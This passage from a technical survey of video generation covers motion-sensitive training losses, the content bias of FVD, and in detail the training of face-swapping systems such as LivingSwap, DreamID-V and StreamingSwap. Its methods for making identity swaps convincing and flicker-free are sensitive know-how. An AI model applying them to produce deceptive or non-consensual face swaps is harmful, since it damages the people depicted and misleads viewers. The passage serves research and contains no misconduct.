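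Their larger test supports the idea that still regions dilute the signal. For each prompt, Hassan and colleagues generated 16 videos with the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 and kept the one with the lowest error. Videos chosen at random scored 58.1 for physical common sense. Choosing by the error over the whole picture raised the score to 64.8, and weighting the error towards movement raised it to 68.2. The method worked best at middle noise levels. With very little noise, the model mainly had to repair local detail, and with a lot of noise, too little of the video remained.

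A model's internal features can contain more information than its loss reveals. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a linear readout of a video transformer's internal states distinguished plausible from impossible videos with about 81 per cent accuracy. The latents entering the transformer did not contain this signal, so the transformer had computed it. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) partly separated such videos using middle-layer features, even at high noise.

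The best explanation for this evidence is that video models learn a good deal about motion, but the ordinary loss does little to correct the small errors that remain. StreamingSwap, a face-swapping system, has a similar problem because the loss is also barely sensitive to identity.

### Other ways to train on motion

*MoGAN* (2025) also argues that the loss undervalues motion. In its example of two videos from the same model, the one with the lower loss (0.36 against 0.39) has ghosting and jitter. This does not contradict Proprio, which averages many measurements and compares videos of the same scene.

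MoGAN replaces VideoJAM's joint prediction with an adversarial loss. RAFT estimates the optical flow of real and generated clips, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the clips using only this flow, so it cannot reward sharper skin or better colours. A second loss keeps the videos close to those of the original model. The method starts from a three-step version of Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters, because a model with few steps produces frames clear enough for flow estimation during training.

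On VideoJAM's prompts, MoGAN scored as follows:

| Model | Smoothness | Amount of motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, 50 steps | 97.9% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Three steps, without motion training | 98.5% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| MoGAN, three steps | 98.5% | 0.98 | 0.66 |

In a human study, 52 per cent of responses favoured MoGAN's motion and 38 per cent favoured that of the 50-step model. When the discriminator judged video latents instead of flow, as in Lin and colleagues' adversarial post-training, the amount of motion fell from 0.98 to 0.85 and the frames were blurrier. However, MoGAN's real training clips were chosen for rich movement, so the discriminator may also have trained the model to generate more motion than a scene requires, which would be a fault in a video of a person sitting still and talking.

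Another option is reward training, in which a separate model scores finished videos and the generator is trained to raise the score. *MoGAN* argues that this mostly changes colour and style, because the usual scorers are vision-language models that receive only a few frames, such as eight per clip. The objection is plausible, but the paper does not test its method against reward training.

Two simpler proposals keep the original generator. *FlowLoss* (2025) adds an optical-flow penalty whose weight depends on the noise level. On robot videos, it reduced drift and jitter early in training. *Temporal Regularization Makes Your Video Generator Stronger* (2025) disturbs the order of frames or blocks of frames in the training data and reports larger and smoother movements.

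### The content bias of FVD

Fréchet Video Distance, the standard score for generated video, has a similar weakness. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) made two distorted copies of the same real videos by warping or blurring the frames. In one copy, every frame of a video had the same distortion. In the other, the distortion changed at random from frame to frame, which caused obvious flicker. The image score FID was almost identical for both copies, which confirmed that their single frames were equally bad.

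The flicker raised FVD by 14 to 36 per cent on five datasets, but by only 3.6 per cent on the faces in FaceForensics. In another example, Ge and colleagues made the flickering frames slightly less distorted than the steady ones. The flickering videos then had the better (lower) FVD, at 310.5 against 317.1.

They also tested whether FVD could improve without any motion. They generated 16,384 videos per model, froze each on its first frame and selected 2,048 that together gave a low FVD. For faces generated by StyleGAN-V, selection reduced the score of the frozen videos from 353.8 to 242.0, still much worse than the 56.2 of the moving originals. For time-lapse skies generated by DIGAN, another GAN, the selected frozen videos scored 115.6, better than the 157.1 of the moving ones.

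The main cause is I3D, the action-recognition network that supplies FVD's features. It can recognise "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone, without using the player's movement. Ge and colleagues therefore propose features from VideoMAE-v2, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled videos. With these features, FVD rose about five times as much when the warping changed from frame to frame. Selecting frozen face videos lowered the score by only 4.8 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent with I3D.

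VideoMAE-v2 also learns by reconstruction, so a reconstruction loss does not by itself prevent a network from learning about motion. A network often needs information from other frames to fill in a missing part of a video, but it can remove much of the noise in a frame using that frame alone.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, repeated the distortion experiment and divided the distance among directions in feature space. Let $T$ be the map that turns the distribution of real features into the generated one with the least total movement. The part of the distance along a direction $w$ is then

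$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x-T(x)))^2\big]$$

and the parts along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. They identified ten directions that respond most to blur and ten that respond most to its flicker. The two groups can overlap, so their shares are not exclusive:

| Features | Flickering videos: blur | Flickering videos: flicker | ModelScope videos: blur | ModelScope videos: flicker |
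|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 66% | 27% | 29% | 15% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 18% | 61% | 9.5% | 9.6% |

For artificial flicker, the new features reverse which of the two groups accounts for more of the distance. For ModelScope, a real video generator, they only make the two shares equal, and most of the distance lies in neither group. Changing the features therefore makes FVD more sensitive to flicker, but a low score still does not guarantee good motion.

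Scores designed for motion need similar checks. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025) tests its measures of human movement by shuffling, reversing and copying frames. Its smoothness measure detects shuffling and reversal but not copying, because identical neighbouring frames look smooth. A second measure, which compares the movement with real human actions, also detects copying.

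## LivingSwap: training on reversed face swaps

The ideal training example for a face swapper would be two real videos in which two people give exactly the same performance, with the same head turns, blinks and lighting. Nobody can film such a pair, because even one actor never repeats a scene exactly. Systems such as FaceShifter and SimSwap therefore compare their output with a true image only when the source and target show the same person. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *ReliableSwap* that such pairs make up 20 to 50 per cent of the training examples. The other pairs have no correct image to compare with, which Yuan and colleagues blame for swaps that look like a blend of the two people.

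Masked swapping avoids the problem by covering the face in a real video. The network receives a photograph of the same person and learns to restore the covered face, so the original video is the correct answer. To make a swap, the user supplies a photograph of somebody else. *Attribute-Preserving Pseudo-Labeling for Diffusion-Based Face Swapping* (Kang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual method of recent diffusion systems. But the mask also hides the expression, the gaze and the light on the skin, so the network has to recover them from landmarks or a 3D face model, which contain less detail. *DreamID* (Ye, Hua and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to an earlier masked swapper.

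LivingSwap (December 2025) leaves the face visible so that the network can refer to the whole target video, an approach called reference-guided swapping. In *Preserving Source Video Realism*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2025) supply the missing training pairs by making face swaps with an ordinary tool and then training on them in reverse.

### One reversed pair, step by step

Suppose the training collection contains a real video of Anna and another of Ben.

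1. Inswapper, a widely used tool that processes each frame separately, puts Ben's face on Anna throughout her video.
2. The result shows Ben giving Anna's performance, but it flickers. Some frames are distorted, and in others the swap fails.
3. The flawed video now becomes the target video, and a picture of Anna becomes the source face.
4. The network has to put Anna's face back. The correct answer is her original, untouched video.

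The loss is ordinary flow matching, with Anna's real video as the clean video. The network also receives the flawed video and the pictures of Anna, so the flaws are in its input but not in its target. Suppose a patch of skin has a steady brightness of 0.5 in the real video but alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 in the flawed one. Copying the flicker gives a squared error of 0.0025 in every frame, while a steady patch at 0.5 gives none. If the pair were not reversed and Inswapper's video were the target, the steady patch would give that error and a matching flicker would give none, so the loss would reward flicker.

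Luo, Du and colleagues built their dataset, Face2Face, from two collections of face videos. They ran Inswapper for 120 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. After removing failed samples, they had 152,221 clips, or more than 300 hours of video.

The reversal came from work on still images. ReliableSwap fed two artificial swaps into the network and used a real photograph as the ground truth. DreamID also used a real photograph of the source person, so only the target image was artificial. LivingSwap applies the same arrangement to video, where it also keeps flicker out of the ground truth.

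Reversed pairs have their own weaknesses. The network trains only on artificial target videos but is used on real ones. It could also learn a false rule from an error that Inswapper makes consistently. If Inswapper weakened every smile, for example, the network would learn to strengthen the smiles it receives.

Face shape is a known case. Inswapper leaves much of the original outline in place, so the flawed video already has Anna's jaw and the network isn't trained to change a jaw's shape. In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, the StreamingSwap paper, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly distort the outline of each swapped face, much as the 2017 programs warped their input pictures. They smooth the distortion over time so that it doesn't add jitter.

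### Keyframes, the full reference and chunks of 81 frames

LivingSwap starts from VACE, a video-editing model with 14 billion parameters, and processes a video in chunks of 81 frames, a little over three seconds. For each chunk, Inswapper begins by swapping the face in the first and last frames. These **keyframes** set what the person should look like, and a film studio can retouch them by hand. The claim that LivingSwap cuts manual work by a factor of 40 is based on editing these two frames instead of all 81.

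The network receives the source photograph, the first keyframe, the complete target video and the last keyframe, in that order. A mask marks where the network may change the picture but does not hide the face. A second transformer processes these inputs and adds its results to the generator layer by layer.

Neighbouring chunks overlap by one frame. Each new chunk starts from the last frame that the network generated, which prevents a jump at the join, and ends at a new keyframe. Without this keyframe, small errors in identity accumulate. In one example, Luo, Du and colleagues supplied only the first keyframe of a long video, and the face gradually stopped looking like the source person. A keyframe at the end of the chunk gives the network a target for the face, so it can correct errors over the whole chunk.

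The method also makes the result depend on Inswapper. When a keyframe had the wrong skin colour, LivingSwap tended to reproduce that colour in every frame. This may be because the training keyframes come from the real video and always have the right colour, so the network doesn't learn to correct wrong ones. Luo, Du and colleagues converted the keyframes to greyscale and trained for another 5,000 steps. The network then had to take its colours from the target video, and in their examples this reduced both colour errors and flicker.

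### Results on CineFaceBench

Most tests of face swapping use interviews and similar footage. Luo, Du and colleagues built CineFaceBench from 200 harder clips, with unusual lighting, heavy make-up, exaggerated expressions or objects in front of the face. For each clip, they compared the person with 1,000 photographs and chose the most similar face for the easy set and the least similar for the hard set.

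| System | Identity similarity, easy | Identity similarity, hard | Pose error, easy | Expression error, easy | FVD, easy | FVD, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inswapper | 0.567 | 0.422 | 3.42 | 2.08 | 66.6 | 73.5 |
| LivingSwap | 0.532 | 0.367 | 3.11 | 1.94 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| SimSwap | 0.506 | 0.385 | 4.62 | 2.22 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| CanonSwap | 0.506 | 0.365 | 3.30 | 1.94 | 104.2 | 111.8 |

LivingSwap outperformed Inswapper, the tool that made its training data, on every measure except identity. Its FVD was 18 per cent lower than Inswapper's on the easy set and 13 per cent lower on the hard set. On the hard set, however, its swaps resembled the source person less than SimSwap's did.

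A system that changes little has an advantage in every column except identity, so part of LivingSwap's lead could come from a weaker swap. The evidence on flicker is also indirect, because FVD is the only score that measures change over time. Luo, Du and colleagues computed the others from ten random frames per video, and FVD hardly responded to flicker on faces in experiments by Ge and colleagues.

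On the interviews and broadcasts of FaceForensics++, the two systems were much closer in FVD, at 19.3 for LivingSwap and 20.6 for Inswapper. FaceShifter did slightly better than both, at 18.7. LivingSwap's method seems to help mainly on difficult footage.

LivingSwap's main drawback is that it is slow to train and run. Training took about 14 days on eight H200 processors, and swapping 81 frames takes 195 seconds on one, or about a minute of processing for each second of video.

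### How much each part contributes

For the ablations, Luo, Du and colleagues trained each version for 2,000 steps and tested it on the 100 hardest samples from FaceForensics++.

| Version | Identity similarity | Expression error | Lighting error | Gaze similarity | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LivingSwap | 0.536 | 2.84 | 0.285 | 0.451 | 2.84 |
| Without keyframes | 0.281 | 2.47 | 0.249 | 0.502 | 2.84 |
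| Without source photograph | 0.515 | 2.74 | 0.279 | 0.537 | 2.80 |
| Masked face instead of full reference | 0.519 | 2.89 | 0.292 | 0.491 | 2.87 |
| Without the 30% least similar pairs | 0.532 | 2.82 | 0.289 | 0.484 | 2.89 |
| Without the 30% most similar pairs | 0.540 | 2.83 | 0.288 | 0.488 | 2.87 |

The keyframes matter most. Without them, identity similarity fell by almost half, while expression and lighting improved. This suggests that the network reproduced more of the target person's face.

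Masking the face did little harm. The differences in expression, lighting and pose were under 3 per cent, and gaze was better with the mask. The masked version still had the keyframes and also received a separate pose video, which may have made up for most of the hidden detail. The visible face is central to LivingSwap's design, but this experiment gives only weak support for that choice.

The last two rows show the effect of filtering out potentially flawed training data. Very dissimilar pairs often contain distortions, because Inswapper had to change the face a lot. Very similar pairs often contain failed swaps, where the original face reappears in some frames. Removing either group brought no clear gain. This is consistent with flaws doing little damage as long as they stay out of the training target, but the test is weak because both filtered sets kept 70 per cent of the data.

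Luo, Du and colleagues did not train a version on forward pairs, so none of these rows measures the effect of the reversal.

A poor choice of keyframes can make a swap fail. On the ten worst cases in CineFaceBench, LivingSwap's identity similarity was 0.073 with keyframes at fixed intervals, compared with 0.224 for Inswapper alone. Image swappers do badly on faces in profile, and LivingSwap spreads the errors in a bad keyframe to the frames around it. Picking keyframes in which the person roughly faces the camera raised LivingSwap's similarity to 0.240.

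### DreamID-V: pairs from a video generator

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) make their pairs differently in *DreamID-V*. They take a real video of Anna and use the image swapper DreamID to put Ben's face on the first and last frames only. A video generator then fills in the frames between them, following the movement of Anna's facial landmarks. Because the generator produces the clip as a whole, the artificial video should flicker less than one made frame by frame.

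Guo and colleagues make two corrections to bring the pair closer together. Landmarks record the shape of a face as well as its movement, so they rebuild the landmarks from a 3D model that combines Ben's face shape with Anna's expression and pose. The generator also tends to produce a different background, so they cut Ben out of the artificial video and paste him onto the background of the real one.

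DreamID-V trains on these pairs in both directions. For the first 50,000 steps, the artificial video is the answer the network learns to produce. Guo and colleagues found that the network learned faster this way and reached higher identity similarity. They attribute this to the artificial videos' resemblance to what the underlying model already generates. For another 80,000 steps, they mix in reversed pairs, where the answer is a real video, to make the output more realistic.

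A last stage concentrates on moments when the face stops looking like the source person, typically in profile or during fast movement. The model generates a video, and a face-recognition network $R$ compares each frame $\hat y_n$ with the source face $s$. The frame's weight is

$$Q_n = \frac{1}{\cos\big(R(\hat y_n), R(s)\big) + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program averages the weights over each latent time step and multiplies the flow-matching loss there by the result. A profile with a similarity of 0.4 gets a weight of about 2.5, twice that of a frontal view with 0.8. Guo and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the recognition network only decides where errors count more. The error itself is still the distance from the correct video.

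Their ablation separates the two directions, which LivingSwap's does not. Variance measures how much the identity similarity changes from frame to frame. The FVD values come from a different feature network, so they are not comparable with those for CineFaceBench.

| Version | Identity similarity | Variance | Pose error | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked face, no artificial pairs | 0.510 | 0.0036 | 2.47 | 2.24 |
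| Real answers only | 0.604 | 0.0035 | 2.74 | 2.15 |
| Artificial answers only | 0.657 | 0.0042 | 2.56 | 3.85 |
| Both, without identity weighting | 0.631 | 0.0041 | 2.69 | 2.21 |
| Full DreamID-V | 0.659 | 0.0029 | 2.45 | 2.24 |

Training with artificial answers gave an FVD 79 per cent higher than training with real ones, which supports the reasoning behind LivingSwap. But using real answers alone lowered identity similarity by 0.05, and only the combination did well on both measures. The identity weighting reduced the standard deviation of identity similarity from 0.064 to 0.054.

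In the first row, the masked version had almost the same pose error and FVD as the full system and did worse only on identity. The usual argument against masking is that hiding the face ruins the performance. Neither this result nor LivingSwap's ablation shows any sign of that, at least when the network has other information about pose.

Guo and colleagues tested seven systems on IDBench-V, their own set of 200 videos. DreamID-V had the highest identity similarity, at 0.659, ahead of DreamID applied frame by frame, at 0.616. They measured this similarity with ArcFace, the recognition network also used for the identity weighting. With a second network, from InsightFace, the lead shrank from 0.043 to 0.011. The 19 people who rated the videos saw a clearer improvement over DreamID, giving DreamID-V 4.15 out of 5 for quality and DreamID 3.06.

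Luo, Liang and colleagues got less favourable results when they independently tested the public DreamID-V model on 200 short clips. Its identity similarity was 0.734, about the same as Inswapper's 0.735, but its pose error was 9.3 against Inswapper's 6.1, and its lighting error was twice as high. Its FVD was 231, compared with 138 for Inswapper.

Strong guidance may partly explain this. DreamID-V applies classifier-free guidance to the source photograph. Guo and colleagues warn that the ordinary form often makes faces oversaturated and unrealistic, so they modify the formula to reduce these effects. When Luo, Liang and colleagues switched guidance off, the lighting error fell from 0.51 to 0.43, but identity similarity also fell, to 0.445. DreamID-V can therefore achieve a strong likeness, but this seems to make lighting and pose less accurate.

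### CanonSwap: swapping in a fixed pose

Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) steadied the swap in *CanonSwap* without artificial pairs, training on 930,000 still photographs instead. They argue that a network that changes a face while the head is turning also tends to disturb the movement. So CanonSwap first removes the movement, swaps the face in a fixed frontal pose, and then puts the movement back.

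For each frame, a motion network describes the face by a set of 3D points:

$$X = X_c X_p + X_e + X_t$$

$X_c$ contains the points in the fixed pose, $X_p$ rotates them with the head, $X_e$ moves them with the expression, and $X_t$ shifts them to the right place. Comparing $X$ with $X_c$ shows how to warp the frame's features into the fixed pose and back. Between the two warps, the source face's identity code modifies the features, and a learned mask limits the change to the face.

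The loss combines terms from older systems with one for motion:

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{id} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{rec} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{perc} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{motion} + \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{mask}$$

The motion term penalises differences in pose and expression between the output and the target. As in SimSwap, the reconstruction loss applies only to same-person pairs, which make up 30 per cent of the examples. No term compares neighbouring frames. Instead, CanonSwap relies on the swapping step always receiving the face in nearly the same position, which makes the step less likely to draw the face differently in the next frame.

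In the developers' test on 100 videos, the score for unnatural motion was 0.51, compared with 0.77 for SimSwap, and the lips matched the soundtrack better than in the six rival systems. The ablation showed that fixing the pose mainly made movement more accurate. Without it, the pose error rose by 43 per cent and the expression error by 25 per cent, but FVD rose only from 125 to 132. Leaving out a small network that repairs the features before the return warp raised FVD to 482.

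CanonSwap's weakness is likeness. Its identity similarity was the highest in its own test, at 0.575, but the lowest of the seven systems on IDBench-V, at 0.397. Raters there gave it 1.99 out of 5 for identity. For preserving the target's attributes, they gave it 3.91, second only to DreamID-V. Guo and colleagues suggest that it preserves the video well because it changes so little. Its 3D points contribute to this, because they come from the target person and carry over much of that person's face shape. CanonSwap is fast, however, at 14 frames per second.

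### VFace: smoothing without training

*VFace* (Baliah, Abeysinghe and colleagues, 2026) needs no training. It is an add-on to REFace, an existing masked diffusion system for single images. Such a system normally starts every frame from new random noise, which is one source of flicker. VFace instead runs the diffusion process backwards on each target frame to find the noise that would reproduce it, so similar frames start from similar noise.

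The program generates each frame twice from that noise, once as a reconstruction of the target and once as the swap. It copies structural information from the reconstruction's attention layers into the swap's. Copying all of it improved the pose but weakened the identity, so Baliah and colleagues copy only the high frequencies, which describe fine structure, and keep the swap's own low frequencies.

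The step aimed at flicker works on the same attention features, $h_n$. It warps the previous frame's features along the optical flow $f_n$ of the target video and blends them with the current ones:

$$\bar h_n = 0.8\,h_n + 0.2\,W(h_{n-1}, f_n)$$

If the errors in neighbouring frames are independent, one such blend reduces the frame-to-frame change they cause by a little over a quarter. VFace applies this blend in several layers during the first 10 of 50 denoising steps.

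On 50 test videos, the changes had these effects:

| Version | Content-debiased FVD | Identity similarity | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFace, frame by frame | 218 | 0.58 | 3.50 |
| + structure from the target | 229 | 0.53 | 2.61 |
| + low frequencies from the swap | 232 | 0.57 | 2.77 |
| + smoothing along the flow | 171 | 0.57 | 2.70 |

Ge and colleagues proposed content-debiased FVD because it responds more strongly to flicker. Only the smoothing step improved this score. Ordinary FVD barely changed, from 232 for REFace to 230 for the full system, so using it alone would have hidden most of the benefit. On a second set of videos, both scores improved by more than a fifth.

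Smoothing has a narrow useful range. When Baliah and colleagues extended it from 10 steps to 20, the ordinary FVD worsened from 230 to 639. Even with 10 steps, some flicker remained, and the time per frame rose from 4.8 to 10.1 seconds.

VFace also keeps the weaknesses of the image swapper it is built on, including trouble with covered faces and traces of the target person's identity. In the test by Luo, Liang and colleagues, VFace scored 0.373 for identity similarity, about half Inswapper's score, and had the highest pose error of the systems they compared.

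## StreamingSwap: holding an identity over long videos

Reversed pairs give a face swapper a true video to learn from, but the network's input also includes the face it should replace. The network can reach a fairly low loss by cleaning up the target video and leaving the target person in it. StreamingSwap, which Luo, Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, adds an explicit identity loss to prevent this. StreamingSwap also has to keep the new face steady for minutes at a time, because it generates video as a continuous stream, building each piece on the one before.

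### How little the wrong face costs

Luo and colleagues used Inswapper to make five face swaps of each of 64 real videos, including one with the person's own face as a control. They then compressed the videos into latents and measured the squared error between each swap and its original in the face region.

Identity similarity varied by more than 0.75 across the swaps, but the average latent error varied by less than 0.05. The control, in which the person looked almost the same, and a mildly blurred copy of the original both had an error of about 0.15. Swapping in a completely different face therefore added less than a third as much error as a slight blur.

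This matters for training because an error in the predicted direction is only a rescaled error in the estimated clean video $\hat x_1$. The flow-matching loss equals $\lVert \hat x_1 - x_1\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, which is the latent error divided by the square of the noise level $\sigma = 1-t$. If the network ignores the source photograph and returns the target video, its loss is the scaled distance between the target video and the real one. This is the distance measured in the experiment, and it hardly depends on whose face the target video shows. Changing the noise level doesn't help because it rescales the whole loss. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the loss is 100 times the latent error, but the share due to identity is the same.

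The identity signal is weak because a swap leaves most of the face's content unchanged, including its expression, angle and lighting. The experiment may still understate the signal, because part of the 0.15 probably comes from faults that Inswapper adds to every swap. A network can learn to remove those faults, and the identity difference would then make up more of the remaining error. Training the network without an identity loss is a more direct test.

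### An identity loss on a few decoded frames

A face-recognition network needs pixels, whereas the diffusion transformer works on latents. StreamingSwap therefore decodes a few frames of the estimated clean video, which takes less memory than decoding all of them, and averages the usual identity loss $\mathcal{L}_{id}$ over those in which a detector finds a face. The full loss adds the latent error in the face region, with a weight that depends on the noise level:

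$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{id} + \lambda(\sigma)\,\lVert \hat x_1 - x_1\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda(\sigma)=\begin{cases}10 & \sigma > 0.5\\ 0.1 & \sigma \le 0.5\end{cases}$$

At high noise, the heavy reconstruction weight guides the overall recovery of the face, while at low noise the identity loss has more influence on the details that distinguish one person from another. Suppose that generating the right face raises identity similarity by 0.5 and lowers the average latent error by 0.05. The identity loss then accounts for about 9 per cent of the total reduction in loss at high noise and 91 per cent at low noise.

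The reconstruction term leaves out the factor $1/\sigma^2$, which would make the term grow as the noise falls. Luo and colleagues found that omitting this factor kept the term's gradients on a steadier scale relative to those of the identity loss. The effect on the results was small. Identity similarity was 0.573, compared with 0.569 for the usual flow-matching error.

The identity loss itself made a large difference. StreamingSwap starts from the trained DreamID-V model, and 1,000 further training steps changed the scores as follows:

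| Version | Identity similarity | Pose error | Expression error | Lighting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamID-V, without guidance | 0.445 | 8.50 | 2.70 | 0.427 |
| Further training without identity loss | 0.241 | 4.81 | 2.01 | 0.212 |
| Further training with identity loss | 0.573 | 5.72 | 2.53 | 0.266 |

Without the identity loss, training made the swaps look less like the source person but improved pose, expression and lighting. This is what one would expect if the network had learned to copy more of the target face. Adding the identity loss more than doubled the similarity to the source, but raised pose error by 19 per cent and expression and lighting errors by about 25 per cent.

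Luo and colleagues also compared seven weight schedules. Removing the identity loss from either half of the noise range weakened the likeness. Lowering the reconstruction weight at high noise strengthened the likeness but visibly changed expression and lighting. Raising the switching point from 0.3 to 0.7 increased both identity similarity and the errors in expression and lighting, so 0.5 is a compromise.

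### Too little attention to the source photograph

The target person's identity can also survive because a network makes too little use of the source photograph during generation. *Mind the RefGAP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined seven general-purpose editors that can change an image or video to match a photograph. These editors are transformers, in which every token divides its attention among all the others. In the editor LoomVideo, tokens in the region to be edited gave the photograph less than 1 per cent of their attention.

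The RefGAP method corrects this without training. In selected layers, it measures $\rho$, the average share of attention that the edited region gives to the photograph. It then adds $0.6\log(1/\rho)$ to the photograph's attention scores before the network converts them into shares. When $\rho$ is 1 per cent, this multiplies the photograph's weight by about 16 and raises its share to about 14 per cent. Outside the edited region, RefGAP lowers these scores so that the photograph does not affect the background.

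On 1,000 face swaps from FaceForensics++, RefGAP raised the rate at which the editor JoyAI-Video-Edit replaced the target person's identity from 60 to 97 per cent. Identity similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.59, but the error in facial landmark positions also rose, from 0.057 to 0.105. Some of that increase may be legitimate, since a different person's face has a different shape.

Similarity improved in all seven editors, but a low share of attention on the photograph did not predict a large gain. LoomVideo gained only 0.017, while VACE, the only editor that already gave the photograph more than an even share, gained 0.277. Low attention to the photograph is therefore at most part of the explanation.

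The correction can also transfer the photograph's pose and expression. In a test that swapped whole heads, it raised JoyAI-Video-Edit's landmark error from 0.043 to 0.085. Applying it only in the second of the editor's two denoising steps reduced the error to 0.052 and kept most of the gain in identity similarity, which was 0.613, compared with 0.644 with the full correction and 0.507 without it. StreamingSwap's weight schedule also emphasises identity late in the process.

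### High similarity without a convincing face

An identity loss rewards anything that raises the recognition network's score, including changes that make a video worse. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*. They trained Wan 2.2 to animate a photograph, rewarded it for similarity according to ArcFace, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, to judge which videos had unnaturally stiff faces.

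| Training | Face similarity | Videos with stiff faces |
|---|---|---|
| Original Wan 2.2 | 0.578 | 7% |
| Full method | 0.694 | 10% |
| Without comparison to many real frames | 0.739 | 52% |
| Without the penalty for leaving the original model | 0.754 | 58% |

The versions with the highest similarity tended to copy the photograph's expression and ignore the prompt. To prevent this, the full method penalises predictions that differ from the original model's. It also compares each generated frame with all the frames of a real video of the person, so that no single expression gives the best score.

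StreamingSwap compares its frames with one photograph, which could encourage the same stiffness. Its reconstruction loss counteracts this, because the real video shows which expression is correct. Luo and colleagues used ArcFace for both the identity loss and the similarity score, and they did not report checking the results with a second recognition network or asking viewers to rate them. The rise in that score from 0.241 to 0.573 may therefore overstate how much more the swaps look like the source person.

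Even an independent recognition network would measure identity similarity imperfectly. *PerFace* (2025) points out that these networks are trained to decide whether two pictures show the same person, and that their scores are poor measures of how different two people look. Viewers may therefore barely notice the difference between systems whose identity similarity scores are close.

The training losses may also fail to preserve skin texture. Robbins (2026), in *Adaptive Identity Anchoring*, argues that networks such as ArcFace learn to ignore blur and resolution, so they cannot detect missing pores or fine wrinkles. In his view, neither the identity term nor the flow-matching loss in DreamID-V's training discourages over-smoothed skin. He proposes experiments but reports none. The test on 64 videos partly contradicts him, since even mild blur raised the latent error substantially. But squared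 error still favours smooth skin where the network cannot predict the exact texture.

### Why long videos drift

A generator that extends a video piece by piece uses its previous output as the history for the next piece. The simplest training method, teacher forcing, uses real footage as the history. The network is therefore never trained to correct a face that is already slightly too red or too smooth. When it runs on its own output, it carries these faults forward as if they were part of the scene and adds new ones. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. According to Shen and colleagues, it makes a face's identity drift gradually towards an average face, and the identity can jump when something covers the face or the head turns far to the side.

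A simple model shows how much depends on the share of an error that carries over. Suppose each piece inherits a fraction $a$ of the previous error and adds a new error $\varepsilon$ in the same direction:

$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + \varepsilon$$

If $a$ is 0.5, the error levels off at $2\varepsilon$. After 400 pieces, it reaches $400\varepsilon$ if $a$ is 1 and exceeds $5{,}000\varepsilon$ if $a$ is 1.01. A network can run for a long time if it corrects part of each inherited error, but it soon fails if it slightly amplifies that error.

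Diffusion forcing, another training method, adds random noise to the real earlier frames so that the network learns to handle imperfect input. *Causal-rCM* (2026) explains that a gap between training and generation remains because random noise does not resemble the faults that accumulate in a model's own output.

*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model generate its own history during training. The model produces the first piece from noise in four denoising steps, uses that piece as history for the second, and continues to the end of a five-second clip. The loss applies to the whole clip, but it cannot be squared error because no real video matches the generated one. One of the losses tested in the paper uses two diffusion models, a fixed one that represents realistic video and a second that keeps learning from the generated clips. Both denoise a noisy copy of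 the generated clip, and the difference between their predictions indicates how to make the clip more realistic.

Tracking gradients through every step of a clip would take too much memory. The training program therefore picks one denoising step at random, tracks gradients only through that step, and treats the history as fixed.

Huang and colleagues compared the three kinds of history with the same loss and four denoising steps. The scores are VBench totals:

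| History during training | Three latent frames at a time | One latent frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Real video | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Real video with noise | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| The model's own output | 84.31 | 84.26 |

Generating one latent frame at a time creates three times as many joins where errors can build up. The score dropped by more than four points with real history but hardly changed with self-generated history.

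Self Forcing reduces drift but does not eliminate it. Huang and colleagues found that quality still declined in videos much longer than the training clips, and *Rolling Forcing* (2025) reports that errors accumulate severely beyond the training length. One possible reason is that the history stays fixed during each adjustment, as the formulas in *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) show. If a fault does little harm in its own piece but ruins the next one, the damage therefore produces no gradient that would correct the earlier piece.

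*Trajectory Forcing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in image quality between the first and last five seconds of 30-second videos. The difference was 2.21 points for Self Forcing and 1.38 for the paper's own method, which also uses partly denoised versions of earlier pieces as history. For Rolling Forcing, which includes training for long videos, it was only 0.56. Wang, Chen and colleagues also note that colour shifts and blur can appear even when the training history matches the history in use, so exposure bias cannot be the only cause.

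### Why a short history is nearly enough

A face swapper has an advantage over these general video generators because the target video supplies the head movement and lighting at every moment. Luo and colleagues tested how much history a face swapper still needs by restricting attention over time in DreamID-V. Normally, each token can attend to all 20 other latent frames in a clip. Quality fell moderately when tokens could attend to only six neighbouring latent frames, or about 24 video frames, and sharply when they could attend to only two.

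StreamingSwap generates nine new latent frames at a time, using the last three it generated as history. Each window also takes the source photograph and the matching part of the target video as inputs. In the simple error model, these fresh inputs should reduce the share of each error that carries over.

Neither the source photograph nor the history of three latent frames can supply details it doesn't show. Three latent frames cover about half a second of video at 24 frames per second. If the photograph shows a closed mouth and the person in the target video stops talking for longer than that, the history no longer contains the teeth that the network generated earlier, and the next smile could show slightly different ones.

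The second phase of training follows Self Forcing and runs through five consecutive windows. Because reversed pairs supply a true video, Luo and colleagues could keep their identity and reconstruction losses. Compared with training on real history, training on self-generated history reduced the pose error on long videos from 6.75 to 6.34 and the lighting error from 0.259 to 0.238. Identity similarity fell slightly, from 0.590 to 0.576. The differences are modest, and the evidence that self-generated history prevents a gradual decline comes mainly from example frames.

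### Speed and the ten-minute tests

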